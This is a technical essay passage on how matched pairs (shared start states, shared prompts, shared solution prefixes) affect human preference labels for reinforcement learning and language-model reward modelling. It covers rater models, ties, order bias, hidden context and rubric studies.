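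This suggests that a better start gives a clip an unearned advantage. Take two segments with the same partial return and the same change in value, but with one taking place in states worth 10 more throughout. Partial return and regret both give a tie. With the fitted weights, before scaling, the better-placed segment leads by 10 × (0.32 − 0.18) = 1.4, and a rater would choose it about 80% of the time. This illustration is rough because the weights come from one small grid and all kinds of pairs together. Knox and colleagues had also taught their subjects the task, but not a rule for judging clips. If people judge this way without such a rule, Christiano and colleagues were asking their contractors to resist a fairly strong habit.

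### Raters who look ahead

Raters who look beyond the end of a clip have to predict what will happen next, and they can be wrong. *Choice Between Partial Trajectories* (Marklund and Van Roy, 2024) gives the example of a robot on a grid that is supposed to reach a treasure quickly. In one clip, the robot moves to the left edge and incurs a penalty of 1. In the other, it incurs a penalty of 2 but makes real progress towards the treasure. A rater who mistakenly believes that the left edge leads round to the right-hand side, close to the treasure, will prefer the first clip.

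Both clips start from the same state, so matching does not prevent the mistake. If a learner has an accurate model of the grid and treats the rater as having the same model, it can explain the choice only by inferring that the rater values the left edge for its own sake, and it will then pursue the wrong goal.

Marklund and Van Roy propose modelling the rater's score for a clip as its partial return plus the value the rater expects after its final state, whether or not that expectation is correct. The learner uses the labels to estimate both the reward for each step and the rater's expectations for each state. If the rater is too optimistic about the left edge, the learner can then attribute this to the rater's expectations instead of the reward. Similarly, in chess, a learner could work out that a rater likes capturing the queen because it usually leads to winning.

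They tested this with two simulated raters on a five-by-five grid. Both were set up to favour having the robot in the top right corner, but one judged the clips as if the robot could pass through a wall and come out on the opposite side. The learner recovered the same reward from both. However, it needed about 15,000 comparisons of clips covering only three states to bring its typical error down to a tenth of the range between the lowest and highest reward.

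When raters included the value they expected from a clip's end state, learning was faster if every clip ended in the same state, because those expectations cancelled in the comparison. The benefit was greatest when the expectations were large compared with the rewards.

A shared start can still make these raters' labels safer to use, even for a developer who assumes partial return. Suppose a rater judges by partial return plus end value, and the developer looks for a reward per step that explains the choices. One candidate is

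$$r'(s, a, s') = r(s, a, s') + V(s') - V(s),$$

where $r$ is the reward the rater really cares about, $V$ is the rater's expectation, and action $a$ takes the agent from state $s$ to state $s'$. When these terms are added up along a clip, every intermediate value appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. The total is the partial return plus $V(s_{\text{end}})$ minus $V(s_{\text{start}})$. If both clips have the same start, the last term cancels and $r'$ explains the rater's choices perfectly.

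The new reward also leads to the same behaviour as the old one. Over a whole task that ends in a state with zero value, the two total rewards differ only by $V(s_{\text{start}})$, which no later action can affect. This holds even if the rater's expectations are wrong.

The guarantee does not hold when the clips start from different states. In the van example, a rater who adds the end value prefers Q to P when Q starts closer. A developer who assumes partial return has to conclude that Q's three moves earned about 2 more than P's, which implies that driving back and forth near the destination is better than approaching it from further away. When both start at 46, the same rater prefers P, and the developer correctly gives more credit to approaching. Even with the same start, training may not settle on $r'$, since other reward functions may fit the labels equally well.

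### What comparisons of clips cannot identify

Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) study this problem in general in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*. They ask which changes to a reward function would have no effect on a given kind of data, however much of it is collected, and whether those changes matter for the intended use. If every reward function that fits the data leads to the same best policy, a developer who only wants a good policy does not need to know which one is correct.

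The step from $r$ to $r'$ is an example of potential shaping, which assigns a number to each state, then adds to the reward the number of the state the agent enters and subtracts the number of the state it leaves. The full definition also allows for discounting, which makes later rewards count for less. Ng and colleagues had already proved that potential shaping never changes which policies are best.

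If raters judge complete runs by total reward, the algebra above implies that potential shaping changes each run's total only by the number assigned to its start. This change cancels when two runs share a start, so it can be detected only by comparing runs from different starts, and only if some of those starts have different numbers. A developer who matches the starts therefore loses some information about the reward function, but nothing needed to find the best policy.

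Other changes do more damage. Suppose the learned reward includes an extra 2 for every move the van makes from one particular cell. If each clip shows a single action and both clips start in that cell, both receive the bonus, so it cancels and no number of these comparisons can reveal it. Yet a van trained on this reward could stay in that cell for ever by repeatedly driving into a neighbouring house, because it would gain 2 and lose only 1 each time.

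An undetected offset is harmless for a language model that has to answer whatever prompt it receives. But an agent that moves partly chooses its own future states, so a reward that is too high in one place can attract it there. Longer clips reduce this problem because two clips from the same junction may pass through different cells on their second and third moves, and the rater's choice then provides evidence about those cells too.

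Even comparisons of longer clips may not reveal a constant bonus added to every move, because it raises the partial returns of two equally long clips by the same amount, whether or not they share a start. But the bonus can change which behaviour is best. Knox and colleagues note that if a task gives a reward of −1 per step until the agent reaches a goal, changing that reward to +1 makes it best never to reach the goal.

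This happened in their study. On a scale where random driving scores 0 and perfect driving scores 1, the reward function learned from the first batch with the partial-return model led to a score of −12.7, while the one learned from the same labels with the regret model led to 0.999. The partial-return model recovered once the researchers added clips in which the task ended early, so that some pairs contained different numbers of real moves. With enough data of this kind, both models led to near-perfect driving.

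Luck also affects comparisons between clips that start from the same state. Knox and colleagues describe a choice between a safe action, which earns 0, and a gamble, which has an even chance of winning a prize or losing 10. The gamble is the better choice only if the prize is more than 10. Raters who judged by partial return without error would rank winning above playing safe, and playing safe above losing, whether the prize was 9 or 11, so their labels wouldn't show which action is better.

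In principle, the raters' mistakes could help distinguish a prize of 9 from a prize of 11. Under the Bradley-Terry model, a rater would prefer the safe clip to the winning one about once in 8,100 comparisons for a prize of 9, and about once in 60,000 for a prize of 11. No realistic project would collect enough labels to tell these rates apart, and real mistakes are unlikely to follow the model so closely.

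Regret avoids the difficulty if raters judge the decision and not its result. For tasks that involve chance, Knox and colleagues define the regret of an action as the value of the state minus the total reward one could expect after taking it. A losing gamble then has no regret if gambling was the right choice. This is hard for raters, who have to work out the odds and ignore the outcome they have just watched.

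### Training raters to follow a rule

A developer can try to teach raters a rule for comparing clips instead of guessing which one they follow. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) tried three ways of doing this in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (reinforcement learning from human feedback). They tried to change only how people expressed what they wanted when comparing clips, not what they wanted.

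In one experiment, the screen showed subjects each segment's partial return or regret, and their choices closely followed whichever measure was shown. A developer could not normally show these numbers, because calculating them requires the reward function that the labels are collected to infer. In another experiment, the researchers trained subjects to choose by partial return or by regret, and their choices again closely followed the rule they had been taught. The third experiment changed only the wording of the question. This moved choices in the intended direction, but the effect was statistically significant only for some rules in some settings.

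The researchers trained subjects to follow a rule on one task and then asked them to apply it to a new task. For one of the rules, the subjects' choices on the new task did not conform at all. The researchers suspect that the procedure tired people out. Whether training carries over matters in practice because a developer would want to train raters on a task with a known reward and then use them on a task without one.

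These results are only indirect evidence about instructions like those given to the Atari contractors. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues assume that both segments in a pair start in the same state, so their subjects did not have to ignore differences in starting state. The study does show that people can learn to judge clips differently, and that changing the wording alone is less reliable than training. A single line about ignoring extra lives seems closer to a change of wording.

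### Getting two clips to start in the same state

The simplest approach in a simulator, used by Wilson and colleagues, is to specify a state and run both policies from it. In a complex game, this can produce situations that never occur in play. A developer can avoid them by letting the agent play normally, saving the simulator's complete state at some point, and running it forward twice from there. The two runs then share the same actual play up to the saved point, much as two answers from a language model can share their first reasoning steps.

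Khorasani, Salehkaleybar and colleagues (2025), in *Fusing Rewards and Preferences in Reinforcement Learning*, form pairs without resets. Their program takes a state and the action the agent took there from the agent's stored experience, then finds the most similar other stored state and takes the action from that one. It scores both actions in the first state, using a learned estimate of long-term reward, and labels the higher-scoring one as preferred. The two actions share exactly the same state, but only because a program calculates the label. Without a simulator, a human rater could watch the second action only in the similar state where the agent took it, so part of the difference between the two states would remain in the comparison.

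People can also compare two actions in the same state without seeing what follows. Abdelkareem, Shehata and Karray (2024), in *Advances in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, say this is demanding for experts when the aim is good long-term behaviour, because they have to know where each action leads. Longer clips show some of the consequences but also give the two runs more time to diverge.

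With a physical robot, someone has to reset the scene between runs. If the task is to place a cup on a shelf, the evaluator returns the cup and the arm to their starting positions before running the second policy. The match will be approximate, because the cup may be a centimetre to the left, the light may have changed, and the battery will be a little lower. Some of these differences always affect whichever policy runs second, so a coin toss should decide the order, as Fisher advised for plants in pots.

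*RoboArena* (2025), a robot evaluation project involving seven universities, lets evaluators choose their own tasks and surroundings instead of requiring every laboratory to build the same scene. Each evaluator compares two policies in the chosen setting without knowing which is which. As with Darwin's pots, conditions can differ between pairs but should match within each pair, so the method relies on evaluators to restore the scene carefully between the two runs.

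Two clips that start in the same place often don't start in the same state. In Knox and colleagues' grid task, location was the whole state only because nothing else could change. If the van had used up the coins it collected, two clips could have started in the same cell with different rewards left nearby. Speed matters too. Knox and colleagues also describe a clip that ends just before a speeding car hits a brick wall. A parked car in the same position would be in a far better state. To match two clips by state, a developer has to restore everything that affects what can happen next, including speed, remaining lives and the positions of opponents.

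Branching from states saved during an agent's ordinary play also yields few pairs from situations the agent rarely visits, which may include the dangerous ones. The developer can choose rare states on purpose, but then has to decide which matter, as Wilson and colleagues did with the crashed bicycle.

A fixed collection of start states also goes out of date as the agent improves. Christiano and colleagues tried collecting all their labels at the beginning of training. In Pong, the agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, which led to extremely long, repetitive rallies. Matching the start states would not have prevented this, because the labels would still have covered only the agent's early play.

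Finally, short clips from the same start may differ too little for a comparison to be informative. For a task that involved keeping a pendulum pointing upwards, Christiano and colleagues warned contractors to expect many ties in which it had already fallen. Two clips of a second and a half that both begin with a fallen pendulum will usually look equally bad. If one clip starts with the pendulum upright and the other with it down, the rater can see immediately which state is better. Different starts are useful here if the developer wants the label to measure how good the situation is as well as how well the agent acted in it.

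## How same-prompt pairs are collected and where the sharing ends

When two language models answer the same prompt, or one model answers it twice, only the input is sure to be the same. How the models respond, and how raters see the answers, can still differ in ways that have little to do with quality.

### From a prompt to a training pair

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI collected comparisons for InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. Most of the prompts came from customers trying out earlier versions of the model on OpenAI's website, with a limit of 200 per customer. For the first version, hired raters wrote the prompts because customers seldom typed instructions into the ordinary GPT-3.

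For each prompt, a rater saw four to nine responses, scored each from 1 to 7 and then ranked them. A ranking of $K$ responses contains $K(K-1)/2$ pairs, so four responses give 6 pairs and nine give 36. These pairs are not independent, because if the rater misreads one of nine responses, the mistake affects eight pairs. When Ouyang and colleagues shuffled all the pairs together, the reward model overfitted in a single pass over the data, matching the training labels at the expense of predicting new ones. They fixed this by processing all the pairs from one prompt in the same training step.

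Matched labels don't determine where zero lies on the score scale, so Ouyang and colleagues shifted all the scores by one constant to make the example answers written by raters average zero. This shift cannot correct an offset that varies from prompt to prompt.

The instructions to raters also affected the labels. Raters were asked to prioritize helpfulness when labeling the training data, but truthfulness and harmlessness in the final evaluation. A useful answer with one false claim could therefore beat a duller, accurate answer in training and lose to it in the evaluation, even though the prompt and both responses were the same.

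*HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) documents a more recent collection of 40,476 comparisons, which NVIDIA released. The prompts came from two public collections of people's conversations with chatbots. Two of 17 models answered each prompt, and three to five raters compared the answers. Raters of programming answers needed work experience in software, and raters of science answers needed a relevant degree.

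The guidelines rank the criteria, starting with overall helpfulness and correctness. In one example, the user asks who won the 2024 European football championship. One response correctly names Spain but gets the date and city wrong. The other gets both right but names England. Raters should prefer the first, even though it contains more mistakes, because the user mainly wanted to know the winner.

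### What happens to ties

OpenAI encouraged its raters to mark responses of similar quality as tied, then dropped the ties before training. NVIDIA's raters had no tie option. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2025), which describes an earlier NVIDIA dataset, explains that the aim was to stop raters from avoiding a choice and make them look harder for small differences.

In both NVIDIA datasets, raters choose a score from −3 (the first response is much better) to 3 (the second is much better), but cannot choose zero. The researchers keep the three scores that agree most. They discard the comparison if those three are more than two points apart, and otherwise round their average to a whole number. If two raters choose −1 and one chooses 1, the average is −0.33, which rounds to zero, and the comparison is not used for training. In the earlier dataset, 22% of comparisons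 ended at zero because raters disagreed, even though none of them could choose zero.

This method misses some ties. The HelpSteer3 guidelines tell raters who see no difference to choose the shorter response as slightly better. If all three raters do so, the comparison enters training as a unanimous preference.

These filters also make the raters look more consistent. In the earlier dataset, agreement rose from 0.49 for the raw scores to 0.88 after all the filtering, on a measure where 1 is perfect agreement. Part of that rise is automatic, because the filters keep the scores that agree. The discarded comparisons may include careless work, but also cases where people really want different things.

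*SciArena* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) counts half of the ties as wins for each side instead of dropping them. SciArena is a website where researchers ask questions about scientific literature and vote between two models' answers. The choice matters when ties are common. Suppose system A wins 40 comparisons, system B wins 20, and 40 are ties. Without the ties, A wins 67% of the time, a gap of 0.69 in the Bradley-Terry model. With the ties split, A wins 60%, and the gap is 0.41. Dropping the ties therefore makes A's lead look about 1.7 times as large.

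Preferences can also vary with the order of the responses. In the earlier NVIDIA dataset, raters preferred the second response in 41.6% of comparisons and the first in 36.5%. Wang, Bukharin and colleagues suggest that raters may favour what they read last, or that stronger models may have written more of the second responses. Randomizing the order within each pair would have prevented stronger models from systematically appearing second.

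### Where the two responses come from

Developers can produce two responses to the same prompt in several ways, and the method determines what can differ between the responses. One option is to vary the temperature, which controls how often a model picks less likely words.

| How the developer gets two responses | What can differ |
|---|---|
| Samples one model twice with the same settings | Whatever chance produces, such as a different example or an extra mistake |
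| Samples one model at two temperatures | Chance, plus the effects of more randomness |
| Gives one model an extra instruction for one response | Chance, plus obedience to the instruction and its side effects |
| Uses two models | Chance, plus every habit that distinguishes the models |

In Lambert's example, a developer asks a model for a short poem about a goldfish, then repeats the request with an added instruction that every sentence start with "g". Both poems go into the dataset as answers to the longer request, with the second marked as better. The two responses then share a prompt, although the model wrote them in response to different ones. Lambert found that the poem written without the constraint was also worse as a poem, so the label reflects both poem quality and whether the model followed the instruction.

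When the two responses in a pair come from different models, a habit that has nothing to do with quality can appear in the winning response in most pairs. Huang and Goyal (2025) studied this in *DCRM*, using 60,000 prompts and a reward model in place of human raters. They trained a small model, LLaMA-2-7B-Chat, by DPO on pairs of its own responses or on mixed pairs, with one response from Google's Gemma 2 and the other from a Mistral model. Turning one response into the other would require changing an average of 427 tokens (words or pieces of words) in the model's own pairs and 542 in the mixed pairs.

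Training on its own pairs raised the model's length-adjusted win rate against a GPT-4 reference from 12.6% to 22.4%, while the mixed pairs raised it only to 14.1%. The comparison is imperfect because each of the model's own pairs consisted of the best and worst of five responses, while a mixed pair had just one response from each source. Pairs chosen in the same way from Mistral alone differed in length by 526 tokens, almost as much as the mixed pairs, and raised the win rate to 15.5%. Using one source therefore does not guarantee similar responses, and much of the benefit seems to have come from training the model on its own writing. Lambert also describes a working assumption in the field that preference data should come from the current family of models, though little published evidence supports it.

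Huang and Goyal also tried marking the Gemma response as better every time, because Gemma was the stronger model. When they trained another small model on these labels, its win rate fell from 14.2% to 10.3%. Gemma's responses used more emojis and differed in other aspects of style, and such differences showed up in the output after training. If the label depends only on which model wrote the response, training rewards everything typical of that model.

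### Conversations that split after the first reply

Suppose the 58-year-old with the pension question sends it to two models at once on a comparison site. Model A recommends monthly payments, while model B begins with a question about how much the person has in savings. The person types "about $40,000", and the site sends this message to both. Model B can now complete its answer, but the figure doesn't respond to anything in model A's reply.

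When both models receive the same follow-up message, their second replies no longer share a context, because each follows a different first reply. A vote on the whole conversation is still a matched comparison, since both conversations began with the same message and each model's first reply shaped what followed. However, the vote combines the quality of each model's two replies with how well the follow-up suited each conversation. If a developer treats it as a judgement of the second replies alone, the offsets of the two histories do not cancel.

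HelpSteer3 avoids this by giving both models the same history and asking raters to judge only the last reply. These histories are partly artificial because Wang, Zeng and colleagues replaced ChatGPT's earlier replies with new ones from their own 17 models, to keep ChatGPT's writing out of the dataset. The users' follow-up messages were written in response to the original replies, so they may refer to something that is no longer there. Under the guidelines, if the start of a conversation makes no sense, raters judge how well each response handles that. The comparison is still fair because both responses face the same problem, but the labels partly reflect a skill that real conversations require less often.

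Continuing from the chosen reply after each label also keeps the histories equal. But most later comparisons then follow a good reply, so few labels show how a model should recover from a bad one. If raters judge only the last reply, their labels cannot show whether an early question, like model B's, leads to a better conversation.

### Models that read different pages

When models can search the web, their contexts may diverge before they start writing their answers. *Search Arena* (Miroyan, Wu et al., 2025) collected 12,652 votes on such models. Both models in a pair received the same question, but each ran its own searches and read its own pages. A voter might prefer an answer because the model reasoned better, or because its search found a more recent article.

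The amount of search material alone appears to affect how often a model wins. Perplexity's sonar-pro won 63.9% of its comparisons on average when set to take in a lot of it, and 57.6% at the medium setting. The same change made no significant difference for OpenAI's GPT-4o.

Visitors also tended to prefer answers with more citations, whether or not the cited pages supported the claims. In a model fitted to votes from about 800 conversations, the coefficient was 0.29 for supporting citations and 0.27 for irrelevant ones. These are correlations, and an answer with many citations may also be better in other ways. Still, they suggest that a vote can depend on how well researched an answer looks.

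SciArena removes the difference in reading material by searching once and giving both models the same 30 passages. Voters then compare how the models used those passages, but their votes don't measure which model would have found better evidence. This suits a developer who already has a search tool and needs a model to write the answers. Someone choosing a complete research assistant would learn more from votes like those in Search Arena, because the assistant also has to find the right pages.

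HelpSteer3 leaves out prompts that its raters flag as requiring internet access, the current date or knowledge of events after July 2024.

Miroyan and colleagues also tested the effect of search more directly by comparing Gemini 2.5 Pro with and without web access. They ran this test on a general chat site and turned off inline citations because these could have swayed visitors. Of 544 votes, 143 favoured the version with search, 156 favoured the version without it, and 245 were ties. Search had no clear effect overall, although visitors preferred it for looking up facts.

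### Speed and display on live sites

If one answer appears five seconds before the other, a visitor may vote for the faster model or start reading the first answer more carefully. A fast reply could also lose votes, because according to Lambert, people who are used to reasoning models sometimes think a model is less intelligent if it replies too quickly.

*Copilot Arena* (Chi, Chen and colleagues, 2025) is a code editor extension that shows a programmer two suggestions for the same place in a file, one above the other. It waits until both are ready and puts them in random order. Tab accepts the top one, and shift+tab accepts the bottom one. *BigCodeArena* (2025) also waits until both programs have finished running. Position and differences in presentation can still influence a vote, so the paper's claim that this guarantees votes reflect only the quality and behaviour of the programs is too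 strong.

Waiting for the slower model makes both suggestions appear at the same time, but Chi and colleagues found that programmers were less likely to accept either one, and so cast a vote, when the pair took longer to appear. They then chose fast pairs more often, which cut the median wait from 1.61 to 1.07 seconds. Even so, the extension received only 11,604 votes for more than 4.5 million suggestions. If people tend to wait only when they are stuck, votes on slow models will come disproportionately from hard problems.

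In a code editor, equalising speed also removes something programmers care about. Suppose one model needs half a second and another needs five, and the slower one writes slightly better code. The slower one will win the vote, though most programmers might prefer to work with the faster one. Holding fixed part of the quality one wants to measure is called overmatching. Equalising speed is reasonable for comparing code, but the resulting ranking does not show which tool people would rather use.

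A programmer may also accept the top suggestion without reading the other. Because the order is random, these votes favour neither model, but they make the gap between the two look smaller. If 30% of votes were like this, a model that wins 73% of careful comparisons would win only 66% overall. Chi and colleagues report a median of seven seconds before a vote, and take this as a sign that people were considering both suggestions.

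*Comparing Developer and LLM Biases in Code Evaluation* (2026) is stricter and keeps only the votes for the second suggestion. A programmer who chose the second had probably noticed the first. But the preferred suggestion then always comes second, so an automatic judge that always picked the second would score 100% unless the researchers changed the order before testing it.

SciArena makes answers look alike by prompting models for plain text and then using another language model to standardize the formatting. This removes bold type and bullet points but not differences in length, and it means visitors don't see exactly what each model wrote.

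### Pairs that share part of the answer

Two responses can share more than a prompt. A developer can take the first six steps of a solution to a maths problem and have a model continue from there twice. The shared context is then the problem plus those six steps, and the label applies only to the two continuations.

Suppose a ten-step solution goes wrong at step seven. If a rater prefers another solution, DPO makes the entire rejected text less likely, including the six correct steps. As *Full-Step-DPO* (2025) explains, a method called Step-DPO was designed to avoid this. It keeps the correct steps as a shared prefix and compares a correct step seven with an incorrect one.

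The calculation is the same as for a shared prompt. Call the problem $x$, the shared steps $h$ and the next step $s$. DPO scores a partial solution by how much more likely the trained model $\pi$ makes it than the reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ does, and this score splits into two parts:

$$\log \frac{\pi(h, s \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(h, s \mid x)} = \log \frac{\pi(h \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(h \mid x)} + \log \frac{\pi(s \mid x, h)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(s \mid x, h)}.$$

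The first six steps are the same in both options, so they cancel and get neither credit nor blame from the label. When the options are two complete, separate solutions, the winner gets credit for all its steps, including any error that didn't affect the result.

*GPO* (2025) compared ordinary DPO on whole solutions with a version that uses pairs branching from a shared prefix. The branching version scored higher in all seven reported results, by 1 to 7 percentage points. On one test the score rose from 82.4% to 86.8%. The two largest gains were from 20% to 26.7%, which would be only two more correct answers on a 30-question test. The method also concentrates on steps it identifies as critical, so some of the improvement may come from where the solutions branch.

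The paper also proves that if the labels favour the step with the higher advantage, step-level DPO has the same best solution as a form of reinforcement learning that weights each step by its advantage. A step's advantage is how much better the expected result is after that step than after the model's usual choice at the same point. Judging steps by advantage is similar to judging clips by regret, except that the comparison is with what the model usually does instead of the best it could do.

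People rarely write these labels, because a long solution has so many steps. *Continuous-Utility Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) describes an automatic method that samples at least eight completions from a step onwards and marks the step as correct if the completions are consistent with the right final answer. The label depends on the model that writes the completions, since a strong model may recover from a bad step and a weak one may fail after a good step. A rater who looks beyond the end of a clip can make a similar mistake by misjudging what will happen next.

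Some errors in these automatic judgements cancel. *Enhancing Language Model Reasoning with Structured Multi-Level Modeling* (2026) points out that its training method depends only on which of two steps after the same prefix is better, not on the exact chance that either will succeed. If the automatic judge overestimates both chances by the same amount on a particular problem, the better step still gets the higher estimate.

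A longer shared prefix also limits what a model can learn from the labels. *CPL* (2024) argues that building pairs around the first error explores too few ways to solve a problem. If both continuations start from six steps of algebra, the label cannot show that geometry would have been quicker. A developer who wants the model to learn which approach to take needs pairs that branch before that choice, and some of those pairs will also differ in many later steps.

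The same approach can work for agents that carry out long tasks. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025) describes a method called CausalFlow, which changes steps in a failed run to find the one that caused the failure, then pairs that step with a corrected one. Running both steps from the same state is easy if the agent has only changed files in a test folder, but a live web page may have changed since the first run, and an agent cannot take back an email it has sent.

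## What a shared prompt leaves open: unstated aims and self-chosen prompts

Two raters can read the same prompt and the same two answers but imagine different situations when judging them. Malaviya, Chang and colleagues (2024), in *Contextualized Evaluations*, give the example of someone who asks a chatbot "Is coffee good for you?" Suppose one answer is about alertness and antioxidants, and the other is mostly about blood pressure. A rater who imagines a healthy student asking will probably prefer the first, while a rater who imagines someone with hypertension will prefer the second. Neither has made a mistake, because nobody told them who was asking, why, or what standard to apply.

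Each of these labels still comes from a matched pair, since each rater judged both answers with one imagined person in mind. But that person is part of the context and varies between raters. A developer who pools the labels therefore mixes contexts, and the data doesn't record whom each rater imagined.

Many prompts leave room for different answers. Malaviya and colleagues had GPT-4o classify 3,580 queries from five collections used to test language models, allowing more than one category per query. It classed 76% as open-ended, 19% as subjective and 18% as missing essential information. Three models agreed in classifying slightly more than half of the queries as needing further context.

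Raters often disagree about matched pairs. In *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026), three experts compared each of 5,651 pairs of reports, with both reports in a pair written for the same query. Any two experts agreed 71.4% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from random choices. They agreed more on law and regulation than on the arts. Some of the disagreement must come from carelessness or differences in taste, and the figures don't show how much, if any, comes from experts imagining different readers.

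Malaviya and colleagues tested whether raters agree more when they know the context. They used language models to write follow-up questions with answers, such as "Do you have hypertension?" and "Yes", and showed these to some raters. Agreement rose by 3 to 5 percentage points when only the raters saw the extra information, and by 3 to 9 points when the models that wrote the responses saw it too. Only one of these six increases was statistically significant. Part of the increase may come from the procedure, because raters who saw the context had to start by checking each response against every follow-up answer.

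The context had a larger effect on which model won. When neither the raters nor the models saw it, GPT-4o lost to Gemini 1.5 Flash by 40% to 49%, with the rest ties. When only the raters saw it, GPT-4o still lost, by 41% to 51%. When the models saw it as well, GPT-4o won by 53% to 33%. Each comparison used only 100 queries, so these figures are rough, but they suggest that telling raters who is asking is not enough if the models aren't told too.

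### How labels average over hidden context

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses the term "hidden context" for any information that affects the labels but is not an input to the reward model. Examples include who the rater imagines is asking, the rater's identity, the standard the rater applies, and even the day of the week if it affects the rater's mood.

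Their main example is a college-admissions chatbot that learns from its users whether to mention the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for students from low-income families. Suppose 80% of users are well off and lose 1 point when an answer mentions the grant, while the other 20% gain 20 points. Mentioning it gives users an average benefit of 0.2 × 20 − 0.8 × 1 = 3.2 points. But if every user votes for the answer that suits them, 80% of the labels favour leaving the grant out, and the Bradley-Terry model scores that answer 1.39 higher, because the labels don't record how much the choice mattered to each user.

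With more than two responses, the result is less like a majority vote. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that, with unlimited labels on evenly chosen pairs, the Bradley-Terry model ranks responses by their Borda count, the average probability that a response beats each of the others.

Suppose a developer collects three answers to the pension question. Answer A gives a plain recommendation, B adds a full calculation, and C is B with an arithmetic error. 60% of the raters imagine someone who would find a calculation confusing, so they rank the answers A, B, C. The other 40% imagine someone who wants to check the calculation, so they rank them B, C, A.

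Answer A beats each of the others 60% of the time, so its Borda count is 60%. Answer B beats A only 40% of the time but always beats C, so its Borda count is 70%. The fitted model therefore scores B above A and predicts that B would win about 58% of comparisons between them, although A won 60%. If the developer had never sampled C, A would have come out ahead. When raters have different people in mind, the ranking of two answers can depend on which other answers are in the dataset.

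Collecting more labels does not solve this. Siththaranjan and colleagues also prove that no method can always recover the ranking of responses by average benefit from comparisons alone. The Bradley-Terry model does recover it if hidden context acts like independent noise with the same distribution for every response. Raters' ideas about the asker are unlikely to meet this condition, because they systematically bias raters towards particular kinds of answer.

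### Choosing a context, then judging within it

In *Improving Context-Aware Preference Modeling for Language Models* (2024), Pitis, Xiao and colleagues split the prediction of preferences into two steps. A model first chooses a context, such as who is asking or what matters to them, and then judges the responses within it. Let $\Delta_c$ be the true gap in score between two responses in the real context $c$, and let $\hat\Delta_c$ be the model's estimate of that gap. If the model assumes context $\hat c$ instead, its error satisfies

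$$|\Delta_c - \hat\Delta_{\hat c}| \;\le\; |\Delta_c - \hat\Delta_c| + |\hat\Delta_c - \hat\Delta_{\hat c}|.$$

The first term on the right is the error in judging, and the second is the effect of having assumed the wrong context.

For example, a parent wants help explaining to a five-year-old why the sky is blue, but the prompt doesn't mention the child. One answer uses a flashlight as a comparison, and the other explains the physics of scattered light. For this parent, the flashlight answer is 2 points better. A model given the information about the child would predict a 1.5-point lead, an error of 0.5 points. Without that information, the model scores the answers as if a physics student had asked and predicts that the flashlight answer is 1 point worse, an error of 3 points. The missing information accounts for 2.5 of those 3 points.

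This approach only works if models can judge well once they know the context. To test that, Pitis and colleagues built datasets in which every pair of responses appears twice, each time with a context that favors a different response. One prompt is for an essay on why pineapple belongs on pizza. The essay about nutrition and history should win if the context specifies those topics, and the one about the food industry should win if it specifies economic impact. Some contexts are one-line criteria, while others describe a scenario, such as a student preparing for a business competition.

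| Judge | No context | Criterion stated | Scenario stated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral reward model | 51% | 87% | 75% |
| Same model after training on these datasets | 51% | 99% | 96% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 50% | 90% | 75% |
| People (100 examples of each kind) | not tested | 97% | 95% |

The percentages show agreement with the intended answer. Without the context, no judge can do better than chance, because each pair has two opposite labels. Stating the context raised agreement a great deal, but GPT-4 Turbo wrote the examples, and Pitis and colleagues designed them to be easy once the context was known.

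The gain was much smaller on 1,000 votes from Chatbot Arena (now called Arena), where nobody had recorded what the voters had in mind. GPT-4 guessed a context from the prompt and the two responses, which raised the original Mistral model's agreement with the votes from 78% to 79%. When GPT-4 could also see which response had won, agreement rose to 86%. This might mean that the voters' unstated aims explain many of their choices, but it might also mean that a context written with knowledge of the winner reveals which response won.

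Models of that time also sometimes ignored the context. Pitis and colleagues told them to prefer bad answers, which should have made them disagree with nearly all the Arena votes. The Mistral model still agreed with 65% of the votes, and GPT-4 Turbo with 39%.

### Giving raters a written standard

A developer can try to reduce the ambiguity by giving raters a rubric, a list of criteria with points for each. In *JudgmentBench*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) compared rubric scoring with pairwise judgement on 30 legal tasks, such as drafting questions for jurors. They instructed a language model to write excellent, good and intermediate versions of each piece of work. The 51 participating lawyers alternated between scoring the versions with an expert-written rubric and saying which of two versions they preferred.

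In the pairwise comparisons, lawyers chose the version meant to be better 66.9% of the time. With the rubrics, that version received the higher score only 54.2% of the time, counting ties as half. Each rubric score took a median of 4.7 minutes, compared with 1.9 minutes for a pairwise comparison. The versions tied on individual criteria about three-quarters of the time, so the rubrics mostly covered things on which the versions did not differ.

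This result is weaker evidence against written standards than it looks. The better versions were usually longer, and in a follow-up experiment length was associated with about two-thirds of the pairwise method's advantage over guessing. The rubrics may also have measured real legal quality that the researchers' instructions to the model did not affect. No lawyer compared two versions using the rubric, so the study can't show whether a shared standard makes pairwise labels more consistent. Yang and colleagues suggest trying that combination.

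In *CoVal* (2026), OpenAI researchers Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues asked raters to supply the standard for judging responses themselves. About 1,000 people from 19 countries ranked four responses to each of a series of supplied prompts on contested subjects. For each prompt, they then rated six criteria from −10 (avoid this) to 10 (do this) and could add criteria of their own.

The criteria show how differently people can read one request. For a prompt about the economic advantages of polygyny in rural Senegal, one criterion was to avoid religious commentary and another was to include Islamic context, and both had positive average ratings. Two raters, each applying one of these criteria, would rank the same two answers in opposite orders, and in an ordinary dataset their disagreement would look like noise.

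In a follow-up study, scores built from these criteria picked the response an individual preferred a little over 60% of the time and matched the crowd's combined ranking on about 75% of pairs. A gap like this is likely when people apply different standards, but it could also arise because averaging removes ordinary inconsistency. Participants gave their criteria only after ranking the responses, so they may have come up with some of them afterwards.

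### When raters write their own prompts

In the cases so far, raters' aims varied while the prompts stayed the same. On sites where visitors write their own prompts, the prompts vary too, and may be correlated with the visitors' aims.

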